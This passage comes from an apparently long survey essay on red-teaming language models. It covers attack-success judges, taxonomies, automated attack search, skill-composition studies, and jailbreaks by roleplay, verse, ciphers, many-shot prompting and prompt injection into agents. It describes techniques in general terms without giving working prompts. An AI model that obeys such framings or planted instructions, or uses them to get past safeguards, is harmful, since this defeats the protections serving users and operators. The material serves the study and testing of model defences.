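Microsoft also found that simple attacks written by hand often worked as well as ones computed from a model's internals. These are useful reports from experienced testers, but Microsoft did not have people and tools test the same products separately and count what each missed, so they are not a controlled comparison.

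### Deciding whether an attack worked

An attack success rate depends on who or what decides whether an attack has succeeded. *What Counts as Attack Success* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 gave none, and most of the rest took theirs from earlier work or left the decision to an automated judge.

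Wan and colleagues gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 answers from two Llama models under attack. The judges all agreed on 928 of the answers, nearly all of them failed attacks. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers that a human annotator had counted as successful attacks.

The choice of judge could change which model looked safer. The success rate was 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3 under one judge, but 3.5% and 7.7% under another. The human labels showed little difference between the two models.

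Some judges made plain mistakes. For example, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. Judges also disagreed about what counts as harm. When one model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding someone's underwear, two judges flagged it for violence and two others treated it as a parody. A judge that only checks for common refusal phrases would count any such joke as a successful attack.

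Human annotators have limits too. Wan and colleagues found that an annotator who can program can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country's history. The paper's first author assigned all the labels. For requests about weapons or hacking, he or she counted any answer that gave the requested steps as a success, even if the steps would not work. The bank program with the skull might well count under this rule. The rule is reasonable for measuring whether a model complies, but it doesn't test whether the steps would work, which a specialist would have to judge.

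Whether a response is acceptable can also depend on the product. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, point out that a model for aspiring novelists might reasonably write scenes that a maths tutor for children should not. A chemist can tell whether a recipe works, but that does not determine what a particular product should allow.

Padmakumar and colleagues say that an automated attacker trained against a typical safety classifier may end up eliciting only profanity, even if the classifier can detect other harms. They widened the range of attacks by having a language model write a separate scoring guide for each attack goal. But they say that judging whether some violations are really harmful still takes specialised expertise.

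### Why specialists are not enough

Specialist testing is expensive. For *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of a defence against prompt injection, seven expert red-teamers worked a total of 144 hours at a cost of about $20,000. Of their 2,894 attacks, 386 worked on at least one model, at about $52 per success. That money covered expert attacks on only a narrow set of tasks. A company that wanted the same effort from virologists, pharmacists and lawyers would have to pay for each field separately.

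Testers with limited time also have to choose between exploring one kind of harm thoroughly and trying many briefly. A security specialist who spends a week on one type of website attack may learn a lot about it but nothing about whether the model helps with phishing.

Many teams have no specialists from other fields. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 22 practitioners, none of whom reported working on red teaming with experts from outside computer science. Some had worked with biologists or cognitive scientists on other projects. The large companies' programmes may therefore be unusual.

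Experts can also share blind spots. Nasr and colleagues describe researchers who had spent years fooling image classifiers and then brought their methods to language models. With images, a simple algorithm had been far better than any person at finding attacks, so they built similar algorithms for text. These were slow and needed a lot of computation, and people experimenting with ordinary language routinely beat them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) lists other habits of the field, including a narrow focus on the model itself, little attention to threats from insiders, and testing mostly in English.

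Amateurs, who do not have these habits, found many of the best-known jailbreaks. The DAN prompts spread through Reddit and Discord, where anyone could contribute. Such attacks can compete with automated ones. In tests for *AutoRedTeamer* (2025), an attack named after Pliny, a pseudonymous jailbreaker who publishes prompts online, succeeded 63% of the time, more often than any attack the automated system discovered by itself. Adding the system's attacks to the known ones still helped, because they worked in different cases.

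Roleplay shows how hard it can be to predict which expertise will be relevant. A chemist has no special reason to think of it, but a novelist or an actor might. *For Those Who May Find Themselves on the Red Team* (2025) argues that literary scholars belong on red teams because language is a language model's largest attack surface. Nobody seems to have measured whether literary scholars find more techniques than other people, but a company could recruit for knowledge of how language works as well as of dangerous subjects.

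Some practitioners want to use specialists mainly at the start. One interviewee in *Organization Matters* (2025) proposed that experts from many fields write the first examples and principles, which developers would then use to train automated tools. This would let a small amount of expert time support much more testing, but the tools might also miss whatever the experts left out.

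## Taxonomies and automated search, and the gaps they leave

Organisers of red-teaming exercises have two systematic ways to look for attack categories that their testers would otherwise miss. They can write a taxonomy, or list of categories, and assign testers to each category. They can also use automated search and reward the attacking model for variety as well as success. Both methods start from an idea of what an attack looks like, which limits what they can find.

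### Where the categories come from

Some taxonomies record what attackers already do. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* sorted its interviewees' methods into five groups: language, rhetoric, possible worlds, fiction and stratagems. Roleplay is included because the interviewees were already using it.

Other taxonomies start from how a model might process text. PIAtlas, a taxonomy of prompt injection, assumes that a model has to make decisions such as who wrote a passage, whether it is an instruction, and whether there is a good reason to comply. An attacker could interfere with any of these decisions, so each one defines a class of attacks. This approach can suggest attacks that nobody has tried, but people who already know the common attacks will probably choose decisions that fit those attacks.

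The most extensive attempt to build a taxonomy from published research is *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, which four researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks released in May 2026. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to list every attack on a finished model, rather than on its training, in 932 papers from a public database. It found 6,366 mentions. Merging different names for the same attack left 2,521 groups. One well-known attack, GCG, which adds a computed string of characters to a request, appeared under 29 names.

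The researchers organised these groups into a tree with 507 leaves, its most specific entries. Of these, 401 come from published attacks. The researchers added the other 106, such as an instruction hidden in a calendar invitation, by drawing on other security literature and reasoning about possible threats.

They also placed every leaf in a grid of 24 cells. The rows show what the attacker wants, and the columns show the technique, defined by the kind of defence it gets past. The table gives the number of leaves in each cell. An H marks cells tested by the HarmBench benchmark, and an A marks cells tested by both InjecAgent and AgentDojo, two benchmarks for agents, which are models that can use tools such as email.

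| Target | Overriding instructions | Persuasion | Disguised text | Images and sound | Planted text | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | 78 (H) | 108 (H) | 125 (H) | 53 (H) | 0 | 13 |
| Unauthorised actions | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (A) | 0 |
| Stolen information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (A) | 13 |
| Disrupted service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

Together, the three main benchmarks cover at most six of the 24 cells, or 25%. HarmBench has only a few methods in two of its four cells, and leaving those out lowers the total to four cells, or 17%. Three more benchmarks added no new cells. The paper's table shows the two agent benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, covering the same two cells, although the paper states that the three main benchmarks do not overlap. HarmBench shares no cells with the other two.

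Closing some of the gaps would require new measurements as well as new prompts. One published attack made models use up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens while still answering correctly. A judge looking for harmful answers would find nothing wrong, even though the attack could be very expensive for the company running the model.

### Why coverage can be 25% or 80%

In the same audit, coverage is about 80% when measured by leaves instead of cells. HarmBench's four cells contain 364 of the 507 leaves, and the agent benchmarks' two cells contain another 45, for a total of 409. The table shows this figure with others calculated from the same grid.

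| What is counted | Covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 6 of 24 | 25% |
| Targets | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Techniques | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| Leaves in covered cells | 409 of 507 | 81% |

The Palo Alto researchers prefer to count cells because the number of leaves partly reflects how much people have published on a subject. Service disruption, for example, has only 27 leaves, but it may be a serious threat that few people have studied. The argument is reasonable, but counting cells is also a choice, since it gives a cell with one leaf the same weight as one with 125.

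Every figure in the table also overstates coverage, because testing one attack counts as covering everything in its cell. HarmBench has 18 attack methods, so it can directly test only about 5% of the 364 leaves in its cells.

A coverage percentage means little unless the tester explains what was counted and how much testing each item needed to count as covered. In early 2022, a tester might have covered every item on a list of attacks that didn't include roleplay.

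### What the audit says about new attacks

In about 18% of the attack mentions in the audit, a paper presents the attack as its own. Most of these attacks fit into the taxonomy's existing leaves, so the figure isn't the share of newly reported attacks that extend the taxonomy, although *Talk is (Not) Cheap* interprets it that way. The researchers reviewed the 161 groups that didn't fit any leaf and found no new type of attack that needed its own category.

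The taxonomy may fit new attacks so easily because some of its leaves are very broad. Sixty leaves each hold at least ten distinct techniques, and the largest, for altered images, holds 126. Someone could file a new technique under one of these without noticing that it was different.

The share of new attacks also depends on how one counts, because famous attacks appear in hundreds of papers and lower the share of mentions that are new. Of the 2,521 distinct groups, 1,133, or 45%, were still classed as new after the researchers' checks. The share of mentions that were new fell from 27% in late 2023 to 15% in late 2024, then rose to 20% in early 2026. Researchers evidently haven't run out of attacks that they consider new.

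The classifications were fairly reliable. People checked 200 of them and judged 92% correct. Two experts who independently classified 115 attacks chose the same cell for 86% and the same leaf for 70%. Claude Opus 4.6 repeated 200 of the classifications and chose the same cell as Gemini for about 80%.

A more important problem is that Gemini missed some attacks. An expert read 13 of the papers and found 85 attacks, of which Gemini had listed 76. The nine it missed were all lesser-known, even though the papers described them in as much detail as the famous ones. The audit was therefore most likely to miss obscure attacks, which are the most important ones to find in a search for gaps.

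Another limit is the source of the papers, a database whose selection criteria are unpublished. It contained only eight of 26 relevant attack papers cited by an independent survey, although the taxonomy already included the techniques in the other 18 through other papers. The audit covers only English-language research and public benchmarks, so it may miss unpublished attack methods and companies' private tests of some of the empty cells.

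### How one automated search works

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, describe an automated search that rewards both success and variety. It works as follows:

1. An attacker model receives the context in which an agent is working and a malicious goal, such as sending money to a stranger. It proposes an approach and writes the text to plant.
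2. The system inserts this text into something the agent reads, such as a web page, and lets the agent continue.
3. A program checks whether the agent carried out the malicious goal.
4. Another model describes the strategy behind the attack. The system compares this description with a collection of earlier strategies and gives a larger bonus for a strategy that they do not explain well.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the attacker to make highly rewarded attacks more likely, and the process repeats. Every 50 training steps, the system updates its collection with successful strategies that it had explained poorly.

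The successful attacks then become training data for the model that the developers want to protect.

The fourth step compares strategies because, if the bonus depended on wording alone, the attacker could earn it by changing capital letters or adding an irrelevant opening. *AutoPI* notes that some attackers have done this.

### Why rewarding success alone leads to repetition

Without the fourth step, the attacker scores 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. In the training method He and colleagues examined, the attacker writes several attacks for the same situation, and the system compares each result with the group's average.

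Suppose the attacker writes eight attacks and only one works, a fake system alert. The average score is 1/8, so the alert scores 7/8 above it and the other attacks score 1/8 below it. Training makes alerts more likely and the other seven approaches less likely, even if one of them needed only a small change to work. In the next group, perhaps three of the eight attacks are alerts. Eventually all eight are alerts and all of them work. Each score then equals the average, so the reward doesn't encourage the attacker to try anything else.

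This is why Perez and colleagues got so many questions containing the word "invisible" in 2022. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) reported an even clearer case in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*. When they removed the reward for variety from an attacker meant to make GPT-3 write false statements, 61 of 100 sampled prompts were identical. In another experiment, also without this reward, an attacker meant to elicit toxic text settled on prompts made almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", which never produced any.

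Varying the defending model can also help. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red often settled on a narrow class of attacks when it trained against a single defender. They then trained it against many models with different strengths. In one test with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, so the attacker had learned to target weaknesses specific to each model.

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to build variety into the search. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, they required their system to find failures across six threat categories and penalised repetitive prompts. It found 47 vulnerabilities in an open OpenAI model, while human experts found 12 with the same number of queries. But the researchers chose the six categories in advance, so full coverage meant finding at least one failure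 in each of them.

*PersonaTeaming* (2025) gave the attacker different characters to play, including a political strategist and a stay-at-home mother. Successful prompts from the original system mostly used historical scenarios, while adding characters who were expert red-teamers produced a wider range of strategies.

### What narrow attacks do to a defence

Repetitive attacks can also weaken the training that relies on them. *AutoPI* cites a pilot experiment by He and colleagues on Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters. They trained it on a set of fixed attacks and on attacks generated by a system rewarded only for success. The generated attacks clustered around two templates, and after training, the success rate of an unseen InjecAgent attack family rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

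In the same experiment, average success across all the unseen fixed attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, so the narrow training helped overall even though it made the model more vulnerable to one family. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 61.9% to 49.5%. A rise of five percentage points in attack success for one family, in one small model, is not enough to show that narrow training generally makes models less safe.

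He and colleagues also tested whether rewarding variety produced better training data. They divided the search into five phases, trained a fresh defender on the attacks from each phase, and measured how often a family of attacks it had not seen succeeded against it. Between the first and last phases, the success rate rose from 20% to 25% without the reward and fell from 50% to 20% with it. The attacks did become more varied, but much of the improvement came from the high starting rate, and the final rates differed by only five percentage points.

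Teaching the defender to reason about each action had a larger effect. When He and colleagues trained it to check whether an action followed from the user's original request, the average success rate of unseen fixed attacks fell from 19.6% to 4.2%. A model that learns this general check may need less varied training attacks, because it does not have to recognise each attack.

### Searching through a taxonomy

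In November 2026, researchers at the University of Southern California combined a taxonomy with automated search in *AutoPI*. Their system works through the taxonomy, PIAtlas, which has six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. For each sub-technique, one model writes an attack suited to the agent's task. If the attack fails, a judge explains why, and the attacking model tries a different version of the same sub-technique.

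The paper makes the case for coverage with a simple inequality. Let R be the share of scenarios in which a model withstands the best attacker who can use only one class of technique. A model is only as safe as its weakest class, so

lowest R among the classes tested ≥ lowest R among all classes.

Leaving out a class of attacks can only make the model look safer. The paper cites Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which withstood a general attacker in 60% of scenarios. When the attacker could only fake a turn in the conversation, the model withstood it in 36%. The general attacker had evidently not made full use of that technique.

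The AutoPI paper compares its system with other automated attackers on 949 AgentDojo scenarios, using Qwen3.6-35B as the target. The success rates below come from runs in which every attacker had a similar compute budget, but the technique counts for the other systems come from longer runs.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked, of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| CtH, trained by reinforcement learning | 84.1% | 21 |
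| AutoPI, reworking one strong attack | 68.2% | 20 |
| PIMiner, using a library of strategies | 57.3% | 22 |
| AutoPI, working through the taxonomy | 42.9% | 31 |

CtH succeeded in about twice as many scenarios as the taxonomy search but used fewer techniques. More than 99% of its successful attacks claimed some kind of authority. A company that looked only at success rates would choose CtH and learn much less about the other ways its model could fail.

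The comparison favours AutoPI in one respect, because AutoPI searches the same taxonomy that the researchers use to score coverage. They tried to reduce this advantage by having Claude Opus 5.5 label the attacks without knowing which system had written them. They also compared the systems at 98 successes each, where AutoPI's lead over PIMiner was much smaller. AutoPI averaged 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and CtH 16.5. A measure of variety that did not use the taxonomy gave mixed results over the full set of scenarios, but AutoPI led on those that the standard AgentDojo attack could not break.

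Against the better-defended Claude Haiku 5.5, the taxonomy search broke six of 97 scenarios, and CtH and PIMiner each broke five. The taxonomy search succeeded with nine techniques and CtH with seven, but there were too few successes to conclude much about variety.

AutoPI searched systematically, but three techniques, including emotional appeals, succeeded only for rival systems. It stopped at its first success in each scenario, so it may have missed other techniques that could have worked there. It also tried one sub-technique at a time, while real attacks often combine several. The researchers have not yet trained a model on AutoPI's attacks, so they don't know whether the extra variety would improve its defences.

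### Starting without fixed categories

Most automated attackers need a definition of failure before they start. Casper and colleagues wanted to begin with only a rough idea of what failure meant and work out the details by examining the model's outputs. In their main experiment, the rough idea was that GPT-3 might make false claims.

The researchers first collected a varied sample of the model's statements. Contractors labelled 20,000 of them as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither. The researchers had added the "neither" label after seeing how many statements were opinions, vague or too obscure to judge. They then trained classifiers on these labels and used reinforcement learning to find prompts that produced false statements, with an extra reward for variety.

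The classifiers marked 74% of the statements as false, up from 30% in the original sample. Many of the successful prompts concerned American politics, although the labelled data contained very little about it and nobody had set the search to target it.

The 74% figure is uncertain because it comes from the classifiers that guided the search, which recognised only 44% of false statements in a separate check. But a control experiment shows why the labelling was useful. When the researchers trained the classifiers on an existing dataset of true and false claims instead, they marked 95% of the answers as false. Most of those answers were toxic or violent nonsense that made no factual claim, so the attacker had learned to elicit text that the classifiers mislabelled.

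Casper and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the method without any prior idea of failure. They still saw some repetition despite the reward for variety.

### Searching for categories of ordinary questions

*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026), part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked for failures that ordinary users might run into without trying to attack the model. It searched for descriptions of whole categories of prompts, such as questions in Chinese about family roles, rather than for individual prompts.

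One model proposes a category, and a second writes realistic questions that fit it. The target model answers them, and a third model scores how badly each answer breaks a principle, such as not being racist. The category's score is the average of these scores. A filter measures whether a question openly asks for bad behaviour, so the search can favour surprising failures. The researchers trained these models on public collections of real users' questions.

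They tried two ways of finding categories of questions that draw bad answers. The first trains the category-writing model with reinforcement learning to propose higher-scoring categories. The second keeps a pool of the questions that drew the worst answers and asks a strong language model what they have in common. For example, if several are in Chinese, concern future technology and ask for a list, those features become a new category. The system then tries questions with only some of the features, along with questions from random categories, to find a better combination.

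Rahn and colleagues tested seven models against 12 principles. With the same number of questions, both methods found categories where the models did worse than in those found by random sampling, and the second method usually improved faster. Models recommended contraband and suggested sexist names for university courses in response to harmless questions. Questions about the future of technology were much more likely to produce claims about AI ruling humanity when users wrote in Chinese and asked for a sequential list.

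Someone writing a taxonomy probably wouldn't include that combination of language, subject and format. The method can therefore find categories that nobody has listed, but it searches for the worst ones and doesn't estimate how many remain. It also misses bad answers that the scoring model doesn't flag.

### Whether these methods could have found roleplay

A taxonomy based only on published attacks would probably have missed roleplay before Anthropic described it in August 2022, but one based on how models process text might have included it. PIAtlas has a class for attacks that change the situation in which a model judges a request, and roleplay is an obvious way to do that. But PIAtlas was written years after roleplay attacks became famous, so it is hard to know whether it would have included this class without them.

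*AutoPI* compared its taxonomy search with rival automated attackers. The taxonomy search had 16 successes using personas, simulations, fiction or games, while CtH and PIMiner had one each and AutoDojo had none. These framings could work against the target, but attackers looking for success rarely used them because other techniques worked more often. Anthropic's crowdworkers may have missed roleplay for a similar reason. This evidence is indirect because *AutoPI* tested prompt injections rather than ordinary jailbreaks.

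AutoPI would have searched for roleplay attacks only if roleplay had been in its taxonomy. It writes attacks for the listed sub-techniques and keeps to the same sub-technique when it revises them. Its attacks sometimes use a different technique from the one requested, so roleplay could still have appeared by accident.

The search by He and colleagues could have found roleplay more easily because it rewards novelty, which does not require a complete list. The first roleplay attack would have earned a large bonus. But the attacker would still have had to write that attack, and it starts by learning from known ones.

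Training the attacker and defender together might have made finding roleplay attacks more likely. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red began with simple orders to ignore earlier instructions and developed forged reasoning only after the defenders had improved. A model that kept learning to refuse blunt requests could similarly have pushed an attacker towards roleplay. But GPT-Red rejects jailbreaks that do not resemble plausible user conversations, which might have excluded elaborate prompts like DAN.

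Casper and colleagues' method would have been less suitable because it finds kinds of bad output rather than the techniques that produce them, and Anthropic's testers already knew that offensive language was bad. The method's final step, a search for prompts, could in principle have found roleplay, but the examples in the paper are short, often ungrammatical fragments, very different from a request to play a character.

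Rahn and colleagues' method might have found harmless requests for fiction that led to harmful answers, but its filter would have made it less likely to find a user who openly asked for a malevolent character. The method also learns from real conversations, including a collection of ChatGPT chats that did not exist when Anthropic ran its 2022 test.

These are guesses about the past, and testing today's attacker models cannot settle them because those models were trained on text that discusses roleplay jailbreaks. A fairer experiment would remove a known technique from both the taxonomy and the attacker's training data, then check whether the search found it again. An easier version would delete only the persona and fiction entries from AutoPI's taxonomy and count how often those attacks still appeared.

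## Whether new attacks are combinations of old ones

Taxonomies and automated search both start from known attacks. This would matter much less if new attacks were mostly combinations of old ones. Testers could then list nearly all the parts, test a model on each part and on a sample of combinations, and be fairly well prepared for attacks that nobody has written yet, even though they could never test every attack.

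This idea is appealing because testers can try every basic strategy many times even when they can't try most combinations. Timm and colleagues calculated that the 67 techniques in their tests allow more than 10⁸ valid combinations. Their 1,500 attacks covered at most 0.0015% of these, but the 1,000 random ones used each of the 23 basic strategies about 43 times.

### Building a dictionary of attacks

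Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, argue that new jailbreaks are "largely recombinations of adversarial skills from previous attacks". They analysed 32 attack papers published between November 2022 and November 2024. For each attack, an automated pipeline compared the original harmful request with the attacker's rewritten version and extracted the skills used to rewrite it. A skill is a single trick with a name and a written description, such as presenting a harmful request as academic work, which the published attacks PAP and AutoDAN-Turbo both do. The pipeline extracted 16,901 skills, many of them overlapping.

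To shrink the list, the researchers used sparse dictionary learning. This method looks for a small set of basic patterns, or primitives, such that adding a few of them together comes close to any item in a large collection. It treats each item as a list of numbers. In its usual form, it chooses primitives and weights that minimise

squared error + λ × (sum of the weights).

The error measures how far the rebuilt item is from the original. The second term adds a penalty of λ for each unit of weight, which keeps the number of primitives low.

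Suppose three numbers describe a skill: how much it relies on fiction, on claimed authority and on urgency. The dictionary has one primitive for each. A new attack features a professor in a novel, and its main skill is (0.8, 0.6, 0.1). If λ is 0.2, the best weights are 0.7 for fiction, 0.5 for authority and 0 for urgency, because the penalty for including urgency would be larger than the error it removes. The method therefore describes the new skill as fiction plus authority. If the description had a fourth number, for unusual spelling, and a new attack scored high on it, the error would stay large because none of the three primitives could reduce it.

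Dabas and colleagues built their dictionary from attacks published before 15 August 2024, then used it to try to reconstruct the skills in later attacks. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* reports that the dictionary has about 397 primitives, roughly one for every 35 skills, and that each later skill needed five to seven of them on average. As the dictionary covered more attacks, a rating of how well the primitives explained the later skills rose, then levelled off at about 4.3 to 4.4, apparently out of 5.

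### Training on combinations

Dabas and colleagues also used the dictionary to train models, a method they call Adversarial Skill Compositional Training (ASCoT). They rewrote each harmful request with a combination of primitives and trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Zephyr 7B, on the results. One combination joined a request for working code to a story that claimed authority.

The trained models gave fewer harmful answers to attacks they had not seen, including attacks spread over several turns. They did not become much more likely to refuse harmless requests, a common side effect called over-refusal. The ASCoT model resisted most families of attack better than OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, with a similar rate of over-refusal. Resistance depended on how many skills the training data covered as well as how much data there was, and models needed practice on combinations of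 several skills to resist the more elaborate attacks.

This is better evidence for the hypothesis than the reconstruction is, because the training relied on earlier skills and the test used unfamiliar attacks. Something useful carries over from old attacks to new ones, but a model can get better at resisting an attack that isn't made entirely of familiar parts.

### How much the reconstruction proves

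A loosely described primitive fits almost any attack. For example, "make the request look legitimate" would cover fiction, academic pretexts and fake emergencies. *Paper2Skill* (2026), which describes a system for turning attack papers into reusable tests, includes instructions meant to prevent this. They list "LLMs trust authority" as a bad description and require a condition that someone could check, such as whether the target reads outside material with citations before answering.

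There are about 80 billion ways to choose five primitives from a dictionary of 397, so a close match to a new skill is less surprising than it sounds. A useful control would be to test how well the same dictionary reconstructs skills from an unrelated field, such as selling cars.

The average rating can also be high when one of the later skills is new. If 19 of 20 later skills scored 4.5 and the last one scored 1, the average would still be about 4.3, even though testers would most need to know about the skill that scored 1.

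Reconstructing an attack afterwards is much easier than predicting it. Once people know that an attack works, they can describe it as a mixture of five old skills. Beforehand, it was one of billions of possible mixtures, and the dictionary did not identify which ones would work. The later attacks also came from only about three months of academic papers, which often build on earlier attacks. Like the 18% novelty rate in the Palo Alto Networks audit, the result depends on how broad the categories are.

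The study can't show that anyone could have foreseen roleplay attacks in 2022. Its papers begin in November of that year, three months after Anthropic described such attacks. The dictionary draws on papers from the next 21 months, when DAN and its variants were among the best-known jailbreaks. To test this, researchers would need a dictionary built only from attacks known before August 2022, but there was little published work to build one from.

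Some of the same researchers have since questioned whether descriptions in words are the right unit. In *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) argue that these need not match how a model represents an attack. They gave 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 papers to Mistral 7B, an open model, and recorded its activations at the end of each prompt. On a two-dimensional map of these activations, prompts from different families of attack often sat close together, though such a map can hide differences in other dimensions.

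Kang and colleagues then chose training examples that were as far apart as possible in the model's activations. After training on 100 of these, the model refused 498 of about 2,000 attacks in one benchmark, compared with 461 after training on 100 random examples. The gain was small, but it appeared at every training size they tried.

There may therefore be far fewer than 397 underlying mechanisms. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) also found that a direction taken from a model's activations on one class of jailbreaks could weaken quite different classes. But not all techniques seem to work alike. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell et al., 2026) found that persona-style jailbreaks transfer from one model to another far more often than ciphers do.

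### Attacks in verse

In late 2025, what seemed to be a new kind of attack appeared. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 harmful requests as poems and sent each one once to each of 25 models. On average, the models gave harmful answers to 62% of the poems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful answers to all 20, and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano gave none.

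They also had a model turn 1,200 requests from a standard benchmark into verse. This is a fairer test than the handwritten poems, because each of these poems has a matching request in prose. The table gives the share of harmful answers for some of the companies.

| Company | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
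| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |
| All 25 models | 8.1% | 43.1% |

Known skills explain much of how attacks in verse work. Bisconti and colleagues class verse as stylistic obfuscation, which changes the form of a request but keeps its meaning. Verse also fits Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalisation.

In a follow-up, *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) added and removed poetic devices one at a time and in combination. They tested each change on 30 pairs of poems and prose requests with one open model, Qwen3-14B. No single device was necessary or sufficient for the attack to work. Adding rhyme turned seven of the 30 prose refusals into harmful answers, but only because the rewriting had replaced alarming words with milder ones to make the lines rhyme. Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that verse works because odd phrasing and missing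 trigger words add up.

ChatGPT's users had some success with verse in the first week after its 2022 release. A careful list of public attacks could therefore have included verse for three years before anyone measured it on this scale in 2025. Many developers had failed to cover a component of attacks that was already public.

In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) followed their group's earlier attack with one that openly combined an unusual style, a fictional story and a request for literary analysis. They report an average success rate of 71.3% on 26 models. According to one of their tables, this figure covers only the ten most successful prompts, so it may overstate how well a typical tale worked. Anthropic's models, which had mostly resisted the poems, gave harmful answers 47.5% of the time. A model's resistance to one combination was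 therefore a poor guide to its resistance to another with some of the same parts.

### Attacks that need new abilities

Some attacks can't work until models are capable enough to follow them. *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (2023) tested whether six models besides OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo could converse in code. Of these six, only Claude 2 could use ASCII, which represents letters as numbers, and none could use a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not.

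The answers that jailbreaks produce also become more useful as models improve, so an attack that gets garbled answers from today's model may get good ones from a later model. Zhu and colleagues applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on ciphers, to science questions. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Opus 4.6, given the most time to think, lost 7.7%.

In *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, Huang, Li and Tang (2024) made up codes and taught them to the model within the prompt. With up to 20 tries per request, this attack succeeded on 86.3% of 320 harmful requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while at least one of eleven older codes worked on 20.9%. They describe the attack as combining two known lines of research, on encoding and on learning from examples in the prompt. It is a recombination, but it depends on the model being able to learn a new code from the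 prompt.

Sometimes a new ability only lets attackers use more of an old technique. Researchers had already studied prompts that contained a few invented examples of a model complying with harmful requests. In early 2023, models could read about 4,000 tokens, and by the following year some could read a million. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reports that the model refused after a handful of examples but could give harmful answers after many more, up to 256. A tester who had tried a few examples in 2023 might have marked the technique as covered. Training the model to refuse such prompts only delayed the failure, but in one case checking and altering prompts before they reached the model cut the success rate from 61% to 2%.

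Longer reasoning gave attackers something else to exploit. In a pilot study for *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025), prompts that made one open model reason for longer also made its refusals less reliable. Distracting a model with a complicated task was an old trick, but earlier models did not produce long reasoning that an attacker could extend.

Prompt injection requires a model that can read outside material, and it can do more damage when the model can also use tools. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, a successful attack had to trigger a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the model's final reply. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The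 wording of these attacks may well break down into known skills such as false authority. But testers would not learn from a dictionary built from chat jailbreaks to look inside an email, or to check whether the model had concealed what it did.

### Testing the parts

Even known attacks are hard to test completely, because revising them can make them more effective. *RedDarwin* (2026) tested 47 known attack skills and then revised versions of them on 50 harmful requests. After revision, the average success of the role-play skills against a DeepSeek model rose from 41.3% to 81.0%, so testing only the originals would have underestimated the model's vulnerability to them by about half. On the same model, the success of skills that recast a request as code fell from 74% to 67% after revision. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was more resistant, with no category of skills above 36.4%.

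Random combinations of techniques can still show where a model is weak. Timm and colleagues used them to find 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an estimated cost of $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An expert who chose the combinations found many more, but the random and expert attacks tended to succeed in the same areas. Their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the two models and five areas of harm. This supports testing a sample of combinations instead of all of them. But the expert and the random search drew on the same 67 techniques, so neither could have revealed a technique missing from that set.

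Developers usually know before release that a model can read longer prompts or use a new tool, which gives them some warning of new attacks. They can then retry old skills with the new ability, including skills that failed on earlier models. They had no such warning of roleplay attacks, because language models could write in character well before 2022.

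## How much a test without failures proves

If testers send a model every attack they can think of and see no harmful output, how much that proves depends on how many attacks they sent, how independent the attacks were and where they came from. One method of working this out uses simple arithmetic that doctors have used for decades. A second method, which grew out of wartime codebreaking, estimates how often the same testers would produce a category of attack they had not used before. Neither method covers attacks that those testers would never try.

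### The rule of three

Imagine a large pool of attacks, and suppose that a model gives harmful answers to a share p of them. A tester who picks one attack at random has a chance of 1 − p of seeing no failure. If the tester picks n attacks independently, then

probability of a clean result = (1 − p)ⁿ.

After a clean result, the tester wants to know how high p could still be. The usual method is to find the value of p at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

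(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

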